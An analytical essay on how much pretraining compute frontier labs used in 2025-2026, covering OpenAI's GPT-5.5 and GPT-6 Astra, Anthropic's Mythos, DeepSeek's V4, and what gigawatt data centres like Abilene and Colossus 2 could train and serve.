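Sam Altman wrote in a memo to OpenAI's staff that Google had "been doing excellent work recently", especially in pretraining, and that he expected "the vibes out there to be rough for a bit", according to The Decoder's summary of a report by The Information. He was also urging his researchers to stay focused, so he had some reason to emphasise a rival's success.

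The quoted parts of the memo are about Google. The claim that OpenAI itself had struggled with pretraining comes from The Information's reporting, which The Decoder relayed. During the development of GPT-5, some of OpenAI's optimisations stopped working when it scaled the model up. Labs are exposed to this problem because testing every change in a full-sized run would take too much compute, so they try changes on small models and extrapolate. But a change that lowers the loss in a small model may do nothing, or make training unstable, in one a hundred times larger. A lab may discover this only after it has used much of the compute for the run.

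If the report is right, it complicates Epoch AI's explanation that OpenAI kept GPT-5 small because extra RL was a better use of money and a larger model would have taken too long. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first focused on reasoning models because it was having difficulties with pretraining. Both explanations could be true, since a lab whose large runs are going badly will find a cheap alternative even more attractive. But one lab's difficulties are weak evidence that pretraining in general had stopped being worthwhile, particularly when a competitor was doing well with it.

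On 28 November 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis made a stronger claim: since GPT-4o, in May 2024, OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run that it deployed broadly for a new frontier model. But OpenAI did complete and release GPT-4.5 in that period, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, considered the gains in line with the extra compute. GPT-4.5 is an exception unless one regards it as unsuccessful or its deployment as too narrow. Kan and colleagues later called it "failed" without explaining why. Even if SemiAnalysis is right, OpenAI did not go 18 months without pretraining. SemiAnalysis gave no source for the claim and made it while arguing for the merits of Google's TPUs, though it does fit Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

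OpenAI already had a project, Shallotpeat, that was meant to fix bugs in pretraining, according to a person familiar with the matter whom The Decoder cited at second hand. The Decoder suggested that the name alluded to the difficulty, because shallots grow poorly in peat. Sun (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reportedly Develops 'Garlic' Model as CEO Declares 'Code Red' Against Google* that Altman had told staff about the project in October. Gemini 3 came out the following month, so its success can't have prompted the project, although it probably made the work more urgent.

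### Better base models before larger ones

In late November, Chen told colleagues about a second model, codenamed Garlic, which used the fixes from Shallotpeat's pretraining. It reportedly did well against Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in coding and reasoning. eWeek's *OpenAI Fast-Tracks New ‘Garlic’ AI Model* added that OpenAI had trained it on a much smaller dataset than it used for GPT-4.5. All of these claims come from one report in The Information about what Chen said internally, so the articles that repeat them are not independent evidence.

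A few days later, Altman declared a "code red", an instruction to drop less important work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) dated it to two weeks after Google's release. Its stated purpose was to improve ChatGPT rather than pretraining specifically, and Sun reported that OpenAI delayed its advertising plans to free resources for ChatGPT. Chen told Bloomberg that the company had declared code reds before.

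eWeek expected Garlic to become either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 turned out to have a different codename, so if those were the only possibilities, Garlic became GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. A remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports this. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Alex Kantrowitz asked him how the models of December 2025 had improved so suddenly, and Brockman said that a lot of it came from better base models. He roughly estimated that new releases had gone from being able to do about 20% of a user's tasks to about 80%. A website he had used as a test for years had taken him about four hours and many prompts to get right earlier in 2025, but needed only one prompt in December.

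His account is first-hand, but he was describing a general impression and said in the same answer that OpenAI was improving every part of its process. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026) instead emphasised RL in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. They wrote that major gains were coming from increases in RL compute and that labs were "laser focused" on scaling it, while pretraining was receiving further optimisations. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI improved its base model without making it much larger and then applied more RL to it.

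If so, OpenAI improved its pretraining while RL was still producing large gains. Epoch AI and Ord both expected labs to spread their compute more evenly once RL became expensive to expand. That may have happened later, but it can't explain why OpenAI was repairing its pretraining in October 2025. Competition with Google and a known fault that was holding back its larger models are simpler explanations.

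### GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* identified it as the model OpenAI had called Spud during development. Earlier that month, Brockman had described Spud to Kantrowitz as "a new base" and "a new pretrain" that incorporated the results of maybe two years of research. He had spent most of the previous 18 months on the GPU infrastructure and training software OpenAI needed for large runs.

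If "two years" means two calendar years, some of this research began in spring 2024, before OpenAI announced o1. OpenAI would then have been working on pretraining throughout the period when its released models were improving mainly through RL. Anyone who tracked only its final training runs would have dated its renewed interest in pretraining much too late.

Brockman is the best source for the claim that GPT-5.5 has a new base model, because he helped build the systems that trained it, but he was also promoting an unreleased product. He hinted at the model's size by mentioning "big model smell", the impression that a large model understands what a user wants, but gave no parameter count or compute figure.

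The claim that the pretraining run was larger comes from SemiAnalysis, where Kan and colleagues called it OpenAI's first increase in pretraining scale since GPT-4.5 and said that Garlic didn't count. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*, published on the day of the release, made a broader claim in its headline and gave no source for it. That broader claim is hard to reconcile with Brockman's December remark about better base models. SemiAnalysis's claim is easier to believe, because OpenAI could have trained a new base model in 2025 and then a larger one for GPT-5.5.

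It is less clear whether GPT-5.5's pretraining run was larger than GPT-4.5's. It could be the first increase since GPT-4.5 and still be smaller than GPT-4.5's run. Suppose GPT-4.5 took 300 units of pretraining compute, the base model behind GPT-5.4 took 60 and the one behind GPT-5.5 took 240. GPT-5.5 would then be a return to pretraining by the standard of OpenAI's recent flagships, with four times its predecessor's compute, but it would still be below the peak OpenAI reached in early 2025. Nothing that OpenAI or SemiAnalysis has published rules this out.

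OpenAI also had a reason not to train the largest model it could. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the company used to focus on raw pretraining capability, but had learned over the past 24 months to balance it against the cost of running the model. A base model has to generate attempts during RL and then serve customers, so OpenAI looks for the best combination of intelligence and cost. Epoch AI had considered the costs of both uses when explaining GPT-5's size.

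He also rejected the idea that labs could skip bigger pretraining runs now that models learn so much from practice. He said that every step of production multiplies the others, and that better pretraining makes the later steps easier because the model starts out more capable, learns faster and makes fewer mistakes. In the chess experiments, models with more pretraining also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. Brockman has seen this at a scale that academic researchers can't reach, but he gave no measurements, so it's unclear whether the effect is as small there as it was in chess.

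### How much better GPT-5.5 was

According to OpenAI figures reported by The Next Web, GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems. It improved on GPT-5.4's scores while using fewer tokens, and produced each token as quickly. But OpenAI had changed both the base model and the later training, so these results don't show how much the new base model contributed. Using fewer tokens doesn't prove that the base model is better either, because RL can also reduce the number of tokens a model needs, as it seems to have done between o1 and o3.

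GPT-5.5 costs developers $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the price of GPT-5.4. A task becomes cheaper only if GPT-5.5 uses less than half as many tokens. OpenAI says the total cost falls in most workflows. If so, GPT-5.5 is an example of the trade-off Epoch AI suggested in its reply to Ord, in which a model that does more work per token doesn't need to think for as long.

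Kan and colleagues had tested GPT-5.5 for several weeks before its release. Almost all of their firm's engineers had previously used only Claude for programming, but most now switched between Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. They found GPT-5.5 better at hard, narrowly defined problems but worse at understanding what users mean, the quality Brockman had associated with big models. When they asked for a new dashboard and gave an existing one as an example, Claude Opus 4.6 copied the example's homepage without being told to, while GPT-5.5 left it out. GPT-5.5's data was much more accurate, though, and Opus invented many of its numbers. One dashboard is a small test, and the software around each model also affects the result, but the comparison gives little support to the idea that a larger base model automatically understands what users mean.

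OpenAI put its SWE-bench Pro comparison at the bottom of the announcement, although it had recommended that benchmark to the industry in February. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released a week earlier, scored higher. Kan and colleagues think GPT-5.5 brought OpenAI back to the frontier but did not make it decisively better than Anthropic at coding. The new base model may have helped OpenAI a great deal without giving it a clear lead, because its competitors were improving too.

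### What OpenAI ran at Abilene

OpenAI wrote in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published six days after the release, that GPT-5.5 "was trained" on Nvidia's GB200 systems at the company's data centre in Abilene, Texas. Kan and colleagues had already said that the training on a cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips was RL only, not the pretraining that many readers would infer from this wording. They also said that OpenAI and Nvidia had chosen their words carefully.

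The two statements don't contradict each other, because RL is a form of training. SemiAnalysis had access to the model before release and follows data centre construction closely, so its account deserves some weight. But it published no evidence for the claim, and others who repeat it cite SemiAnalysis. Its phrase "It never achieved that scale" could also mean either that the pretraining run never used 100,000 chips or that no part of the training did. The most likely reading is that OpenAI pretrained GPT-5.5 on other hardware and used Abilene for RL, but OpenAI has not said where it pretrained the model.

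GPT-5.5 did not depend on a gigawatt data centre. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimated Abilene's capacity at 0.6 gigawatts in the spring of 2026, with four of eight buildings operating. Another edition gave 0.3 gigawatts, also with four buildings. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 before Abilene reached its planned 1.2 gigawatts, so the company's return to larger pretraining began on smaller sites.

### Claude Mythos Preview

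In the weeks before GPT-5.5 appeared, people in San Francisco's AI industry were also talking about Capybara. Kan and colleagues say it was the codename for Anthropic's newest pretraining run, presumably the one behind Claude Mythos Preview. They had no access to Mythos when they wrote, so they relied on published scores and prices.

Those scores suggest a large improvement. Mythos reached 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, 19 points above GPT-5.5. On the older SWE-bench Verified, it improved by more than 10 points when many people thought scores had nearly peaked. Opus 4.7 was only a small improvement on Opus 4.6 in the firm's daily use. If better RL methods were the main cause of Mythos's lead, Opus 4.7 should have gained from them too. The difference suggests that the base model mattered, although Anthropic could also have given Mythos much more RL.

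Opus 4.7 may also have a new base model, which further complicates the comparison with Mythos. Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. A model learns to use one particular division of text during pretraining, so changing the tokenizer requires either pretraining again or substantially retraining the existing model. If Anthropic did pretrain again, the comparison would be between two new base models of different sizes and would not isolate the effect of new pretraining.

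The improvement on SWE-bench Verified is also less reliable than the one on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the older benchmark in February 2026, after finding that GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had all memorised some of the answers. The benchmark's tasks come from popular public software projects, which every lab's pretraining data includes. A larger base model could memorise more of that text and score higher without being better at programming. SWE-bench Pro uses private projects, and public ones with more restrictive licences, to reduce this effect. Kan and colleagues think these measures help but don't fully solve the problem.

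### Prices and parameter counts

OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-5.5, and Anthropic hasn't published the size of Mythos, so a parameter count quoted for either model is a guess unless its author shows how they arrived at it. Commercial websites that list such counts aren't evidence of how much pretraining the models received.

Prices look more informative because a larger model costs more to run. Mythos costs about five times as much per token as Opus. If price is proportional to the number of active parameters, Mythos has about five times as many. It would then have needed about 25 times (5²) as much pretraining compute under compute-optimal scaling, where training text grows in proportion to model size, or five times as much if both models were trained on the same amount of text. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.5 would have needed between two and four times as much pretraining compute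 as GPT-5.4.

Anthropic's price list shows that price is an unreliable guide to a model's size. The company charged six times the normal price for a fast mode that ran the same Opus model about 2.5 times as fast. That price difference is larger than the one between Opus and Mythos, even though the number of parameters is the same in both modes. Opus 4.7's new tokenizer also raised the cost of a task, because it splits the same text into up to 35% more tokens while the price per token stayed the same. A lab's prices reflect its shortage of chips and its customers' willingness to pay, which may account for much of the price gap between Mythos and Opus.

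The Chinese lab DeepSeek published more about its new base models than either company. In April 2026 it released V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token. Its predecessor V3, the base model for R1, has 671 billion and uses 37 billion. Pretraining V4-Pro therefore took about 1.3 times as much compute per token as pretraining V3, even though V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters in total. DeepSeek also released V4-Flash, which is smaller than V3 and uses only 13 billion parameters per token.

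### Pretraining's share of the chips

Even a precise figure for GPT-5.5's pretraining compute would not show whether pretraining's share of training compute had risen. The claim about Abilene can be used to estimate how far that share might have fallen. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 imply that its training run took between 120,000 and 550,000 chip-months on Nvidia's older H100 chips. A GB200 chip can do about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so the cluster that SemiAnalysis describes would supply the equivalent of 250,000 H100 chip-months every month.

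Suppose pretraining GPT-5.5 took as much chip time as GPT-4.5's run, and OpenAI then used the whole cluster for two months of RL. RL would account for 500,000 chip-months, and pretraining would make up between 19% and 52% of the total chip time. Pretraining's share was about 99% under the old ratio of 100 to 1 between pretraining and post-training. Its share would be higher if counted in operations, as in Nesov's estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI may have used fewer chips or run them for less time, so these percentages only indicate what is possible.

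By June 2026, OpenAI's executives were defending pretraining in public but had not disclosed how much of it the company did. That month, in Latent Space's interview *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), Chen explained why he thought pretraining was not dead and why he still believed in scaling laws. OpenAI could act on that belief by making each pretraining run larger than the last and still use most of its additional chip time for RL.

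## 2026: what gigawatt data centres can train and what else needs them

By the end of November 2026, two data centres could each supply more than a gigawatt of electricity to their computing hardware. A lab that used a whole site of that size for four months could do about ten times as much training as xAI did for Grok 4. A lab with such a site may still choose not to do a run that large, because it would need a great deal of text and produce a model that is expensive to serve, and because the same chips could be used to serve customers, run experiments or do RL.

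### Operating and planned sites

Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its main measure is IT power, the most electricity that a site's chips, servers and network equipment can draw. Epoch also counts each site's chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Site | Users | Operating IT power | Planned IT power | Operating compute (H100-equivalents) |
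|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW, early 2027 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW, early 2028 | 818,000 |
| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | possibly Google DeepMind | 368 MW | 368 MW | 637,000 |
| Goodnight, Texas | possibly Google DeepMind | none in July 2026 | 1,006 MW, late 2027 | none in July 2026 |

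Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI and now part of SpaceX. It joined the gigawatt class very recently, since Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed it at 946 MW on 6 November. All these figures are rough. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle could well be operating at anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW.

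Power is also an imperfect guide to compute. Amazon's New Carlisle site uses Trainium2 chips, which do fewer operations per watt than Nvidia's newest chips, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026). The site draws more power than Abilene but supplies a fifth less compute.

The figure for Abilene is partly a projection. Oracle, which owns the chips there, said on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) assumes that the last two started operating around 1 November, because an earlier building took seven months from the same stage of construction. With them, the site would have 302,400 Nvidia B300 chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, and about 100,000 chips of the older GB200 generation. OpenAI's planned 1.2 gigawatts and Epoch AI's 824 MW refer to the same eight buildings,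 but the larger figure includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts these at 44 MW per building, on top of 103 MW of IT power.

Google had no site in Epoch AI's top five, the smallest of which had 636 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* (2026) dates most of that site's capacity to September, when a drone filmed its cooling fans turning, but Epoch AI is unsure whether DeepMind uses the site. The first building at Goodnight was due in mid-December, according to Epoch AI's *Goodnight* (2026), though Epoch AI is also unsure that this site is Google's. Google needs a single giant site less than its rivals do, because it has trained Gemini models across several data centres since 2023.

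### What a gigawatt can train

A GB200 chip and its share of the server draw 1,833 watts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Networking and other equipment add about 14%, for a total of 2,090 watts, so a gigawatt of IT power runs about 480,000 chips. With the number rounded to half a million, and with each chip doing 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a lab that keeps the chips at 40% of their peak speed for 120 days gets

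500,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (120 × 86,400) ≈ 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The gigawatt run would be about 250 times as large as GPT-4's, which took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and ten times as large as Grok 4's, which took about 5 × 10²⁶. Grok 4's total includes RL. If RL made up a fifth of it, as Nesov's ratio implies, the gigawatt run would use 13 times as much pretraining compute as Grok 4. It would be 13 to 58 times as large as GPT-4.5's run, depending on where in Epoch AI's range GPT-4.5's compute falls.

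The result changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 8-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |
| 60 days instead of 120 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Half of the site | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 25% of peak speed instead of 40% | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |
| A gigawatt that includes cooling, as at Abilene | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Trainium2 chips, as at New Carlisle | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |
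| 8-bit arithmetic, half of the site and 60 days | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |

Numerical precision affects the estimate most. Chips do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8 bits. That would favour the higher figure. But a lab may not keep the faster arithmetic units as busy, and it usually does the most sensitive parts of the calculation at higher precision. The last row is perhaps the most realistic, since a lab with customers is unlikely to give a whole site to one run for four months. That run would still use five times the total compute used to train Grok 4.

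### Finding 130 trillion tokens

Under the compute-optimal rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use a model with about 6.5 trillion parameters and 130 trillion tokens of text. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025.

Those numbers are for a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Most frontier labs are thought to build sparse models (mixture-of-experts networks), which do best with more text per active parameter, meaning each parameter used for a given token, though how much more is uncertain. Suppose the network uses one parameter in eight and the best ratio triples, to 60 tokens per active parameter. The same compute would then train a model with 3.7 trillion active parameters, 30 trillion in total, on 224 trillion tokens. Sparsity reduces the compute needed for each token the model produces, but it increases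 both the text a lab has to find and the memory the model takes up.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the stock of public human-written text was worth about 300 trillion training tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate already accounts for text quality and for training on the same text several times. Either run would fit within the central estimate, though the sparse one would use three quarters of it. Neither would fit at the low end of the range, and no single lab has access to all the public text.

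Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same data up to four times is almost as good as training on new data, but that further repetition helps less. With four passes, the dense model needs about 33 trillion distinct tokens, slightly fewer than Alibaba had, and the sparse one needs 56 trillion. However, their experiments used models of at most 9 billion parameters, and a much larger model may memorise repeated text sooner.

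A lab can also have an existing model write training text. Generating 100 trillion tokens with a model that has 1 trillion active parameters would take 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 4% of the gigawatt run. Generation uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does, so at Nesov's ratio it would take about 16% as much chip time, which a lab could spare. It is much less clear how much a larger model can learn from text written by a smaller one, except where a program can check the text, as with solved mathematics problems and working code.

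A lab that can't find enough text can use the compute for a larger model instead, and Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives the penalty. If both exponents are 0.35, the model-size and data terms are equal at the best split. Halving the data and doubling the model multiplies one term by 1.27 and the other by 0.78, which raises their sum by 3%, equivalent to losing about 15% of the compute. With a quarter of the ideal data and four times the parameters, the sum rises by 12%, equivalent to losing about half the compute. A moderate shortage of text is therefore a weak reason not to do a large run, provided that the lab can use a model with 13 or 26 trillion parameters.

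### The size a lab can serve

To produce a token, chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. No single chip has enough memory for a frontier model, so labs split the model across many chips, which exchange intermediate results several times in each layer of the network. They can do this quickly only within a scale-up domain, a group of chips joined by links many times faster than those between domains.

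An older server of eight H100s forms a domain with about 0.6 terabytes of memory. A rack of 72 GB200 chips has about 14 terabytes, a rack of 72 GB300 chips about 20, and a group of 256 of Google's seventh-generation TPUs about 50. At one byte per parameter, the dense model takes up 6.5 terabytes, so it fits in a GB200 rack with about half the memory left for users' conversations. The sparse model takes up 30 terabytes and fits only in the TPU group. At half a byte per parameter, it would also fit in a GB300 rack, but its answers might be worse.

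Even a model that fits in memory may be slow. A GB200 chip reads about 8 terabytes per second from memory, so a rack needs 11 milliseconds to read all of the dense model's parameters. That limits each user to about 90 tokens per second, before counting the time chips spend communicating. A user would wait several minutes for a model to reason through tens of thousands of tokens.

These limits are not strict, because careful engineering can make up for small domains. DeepSeek's report on V3 describes generating text with the model on 320 chips in 40 separate eight-chip servers. However, serving an oversized model this way, or training it with RL, is slower and takes more chips.

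The arithmetic per token is a harder limit. The dense model needs about 130 times as many operations per token as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion parameters for each token. If OpenAI used a whole gigawatt site to serve the dense model, in 8-bit arithmetic and at 10% of peak speed (the efficiency Denain and Wu assume for RL), the site would produce about 1.7 trillion tokens a day. OpenAI has around one billion users, so each would get about 1,700 tokens a day, which isn't enough for one long piece of reasoning. A lab could sell such a model at a high price to a small number of customers, but could not make it the default in a popular chatbot.

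The usual solution is to train a smaller model on more text, but the shortage of text limits this. Using 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model with 1 trillion active parameters would take about 830 trillion tokens, nearly three times Epoch AI's central estimate of the stock. With 300 trillion tokens, a model would need at least 2.8 trillion active parameters to use all that compute. A lab that wanted 1 trillion active parameters and had 130 trillion tokens could use only 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which a gigawatt site supplies in 18 days. That would still be about twice the compute used to pretrain Grok 4.

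Alternatively, a lab could train the huge model, keep it for internal use and distil it into smaller ones to sell. Pretraining compute would then have risen sharply without the lab releasing a model of that size.

### Other uses for the chips

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. The gigawatt run needs about 1.26 million for four months, which is 72% of what OpenAI used and more than Anthropic used.

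OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, so a one-gigawatt run would use at most a fifth of either company's capacity. OpenAI could also afford such a run. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a gigawatt of IT power at $38 billion. If the site lasts five years, using it for 120 days costs about $2.5 billion, plus electricity. That $2.5 billion is 5% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

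But only a small part of a lab's total capacity is available for final training runs. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving and research and development, and most of its 2024 research compute went to experiments. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled smoothly during 2026, it averaged about 3.8 million H100-equivalents. Suppose half of that went to research and development, and 9.6% of that half went to final runs of released models, which was OpenAI's share of spending in 2024. Final runs would then have had about 180,000 H100-equivalents for the whole year, while the gigawatt run needs the equivalent of 415,000 for a year. With MiniMax's higher share of 22.6%, OpenAI would have had about 430,000, just enough for one such run if it used none for other training, including RL.

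OpenAI could change these proportions, and a company planning an unusually large run presumably would. It would have to take the chips from other uses, which were becoming more valuable in 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Its spending on compute reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next, and hourly GPU rental prices rose by around 30% across the industry. When customers want more than a lab can serve, the lab could use the chips in a long training run to serve them instead.

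SpaceXAI has gone furthest in this direction. It agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) also lists the coding company Cursor as a user. Until these agreements end, SpaceXAI can't use all of Colossus 2, the largest site in the table, for its own models. Anthropic gained a large amount of compute in Tennessee without building anything there.

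Google and Meta divide their chips among several parts of the company. Google expected just over half of its machine-learning compute in 2026 to go to its cloud business, which serves Gemini to companies and rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic. According to outside estimates, Meta used about half of its chips in mid-2025 for the systems that choose advertisements and posts. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned roughly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Meta about 2.3 million, but neither company's AI lab clearly had more compute available than OpenAI.

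### Why build one large site?

In pretraining, all the chips work on the same parameters and have to combine their results at every step. The dense model's 130 trillion tokens, divided into batches of 100 million, make 1.3 million steps, one every 8 seconds. If a lab splits the run between two sites, each site must send the other its proposed change to every parameter within those 8 seconds. At two bytes per parameter, this is 13 terabytes per step, or 13 terabits per second.

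RL needs much less bandwidth between sites. A site that only generates attempts has to receive updated parameters from time to time and send back finished text, which is far smaller. If it receives a new 8-bit copy of the model every five minutes, the link carries 0.17 terabits per second, about a seventy-fifth as much. A lab that intended to grow only its RL and its serving could put its chips wherever power was available and would not need gigawatt sites. On this argument, the existence of those sites suggests that the labs want at least the option of a very large pretraining run.

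This is weak evidence, because developers have ordinary reasons to build large sites. Abilene has its own gas power plant and a one-gigawatt substation, and a developer who has paid for those will want to put as many buildings next to them as the power can supply. It is also possible, though difficult, to split pretraining across sites, since a single pair of optical fibres can carry tens of terabits per second. And a site in Epoch AI's data isn't always a single cluster, because Epoch AI groups buildings within about 10 kilometres of each other that have the same owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them.

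OpenAI's decisions are mixed evidence of whether it wants the largest possible single cluster. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* reports that OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the adjacent expansion. A company set on building the largest possible cluster would have been reluctant to move that capacity. However, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) describes another OpenAI site, with 1,400 MW planned, only 20 kilometres from Abilene. At that distance, OpenAI could lay enough fibre to use both sites for one run. Abilene holds only about a seventh of the 5 to 6 gigawatts forecast for OpenAI, so most of the company's compute is elsewhere.

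Single data centres may soon be too small for training runs to keep growing at their past rate. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, and its power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, expected no site meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 should reach about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2027. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million by late 2027 if past trends continued. A lab that wanted to stay on that trend would probably have to train across several sites, or use more of its compute for RL, which is easier to divide among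 sites.

### From power-on to a released model

New chips take some time to install and use for training before they yield a model. Oracle delivered the first racks to Abilene in June 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the first building became fully operational in late September and the second in late December. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, about seven months after the first building became fully operational and four months after the second.

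OpenAI had only those two buildings at Abilene at the time. The day before the release, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operating there, and Epoch AI then lowered its estimate from four buildings to two, according to its *Changelog*. The two buildings hold about 100,000 GB200 chips, the same number as the cluster that Kan and colleagues said OpenAI had used only for RL. If Kan and colleagues are right, the interval of four to seven months covers RL, testing and release, but no pretraining.

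xAI was about as fast. Colossus 1 reached 200,000 H100-equivalents in mid-February 2025, and Grok 4 came out less than five months later. Grok 4's pretraining was no larger than Grok 3's, so here too the new chips seem to have been used mostly for RL.

If a lab also pretrains at a new site, the model's release is delayed by the length of that run. If pretraining takes four months and everything after it takes another four, a model pretrained on all of Abilene from 1 November 2026 would come out around July 2027. Either stage could be shorter, and a lab can start training in the first buildings while contractors finish the rest, as OpenAI did with RL.

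The same timetable limits which pretraining runs could have produced the models of 2026. New Carlisle had the equivalent of about 690,000 H100s in late March. If Anthropic had used all of them for 120 days, it would have finished a run of 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in late July and could have released the model in late November. OpenAI had less computing power at Abilene, where the third and fourth buildings started operating only around late May. A 120-day pretraining run on the first four buildings would have ended in the second half of September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

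## September to December 2026: GPT-6 Astra and the evidence from the largest runs

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, told reporters that the model had involved the company's largest training run "by far" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). He said it was "the first time we've pretrained on more than 100,000 GPUs" at the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas.

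Clark's verb matters because OpenAI had also written that GPT-5.5 "was trained" at Abilene, and Kan and colleagues said that this meant RL only. The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 also quotes Clark talking about pretraining in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), so a misquotation is unlikely. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* is vaguer and mentions only a "training run" on that many GPUs. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked Brockman whether Astra was a new pretrain. Brockman declined to discuss internal details and gave the figure of 100,000 GPUs for the run as a whole.

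Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the hardware as "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72", according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). He must have meant 100,000 GPUs, although the article treats the figure as a count of racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs and draws about 140 kilowatts, so 100,000 racks would need 14 gigawatts, more than ten times what Abilene can supply.

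OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research in pretraining, RL and alignment without specifying how much each contributed. Clark's remark is therefore the best public evidence that OpenAI's pretraining grew. The remark gives the number of chips but not how long they ran.

### A run of about 10²⁷ FLOP

OpenAI has not published Astra's training compute, but the method used above for a gigawatt site gives a rough figure. If 100,000 GB200 chips run for 120 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they perform

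100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (120 × 86,400) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The total could be twice as large with 8-bit arithmetic. The 120 days are an assumption. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that training took 90 to 120 days but gives no source. Its cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion relies on the same unsourced duration, multiplied by 100,000 GPUs and a rental price of $2.50 to $3.50 an hour.

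The site's history gives a better idea of how long the run could have been. Abilene did not have 100,000 chips in full operation until late December 2025. If Kan and colleagues are right, OpenAI then used this cluster for GPT-5.5's RL, so Astra could not have had all of it until GPT-5.5 was nearly finished. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, 133 days before Astra. OpenAI also had to fit Astra's RL and safety testing into that period, which leaves little time for four months of pretraining on the full cluster.

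One hint of an earlier start is Sam Altman's remark on 12 March that OpenAI was training "right now on the first site in Abilene" what he expected to be the best model in the world. *GPT-6*, a web page that collects remarks about the model, interprets this as a reference to GPT-6. He could equally have meant GPT-5.5, which was released six weeks later.

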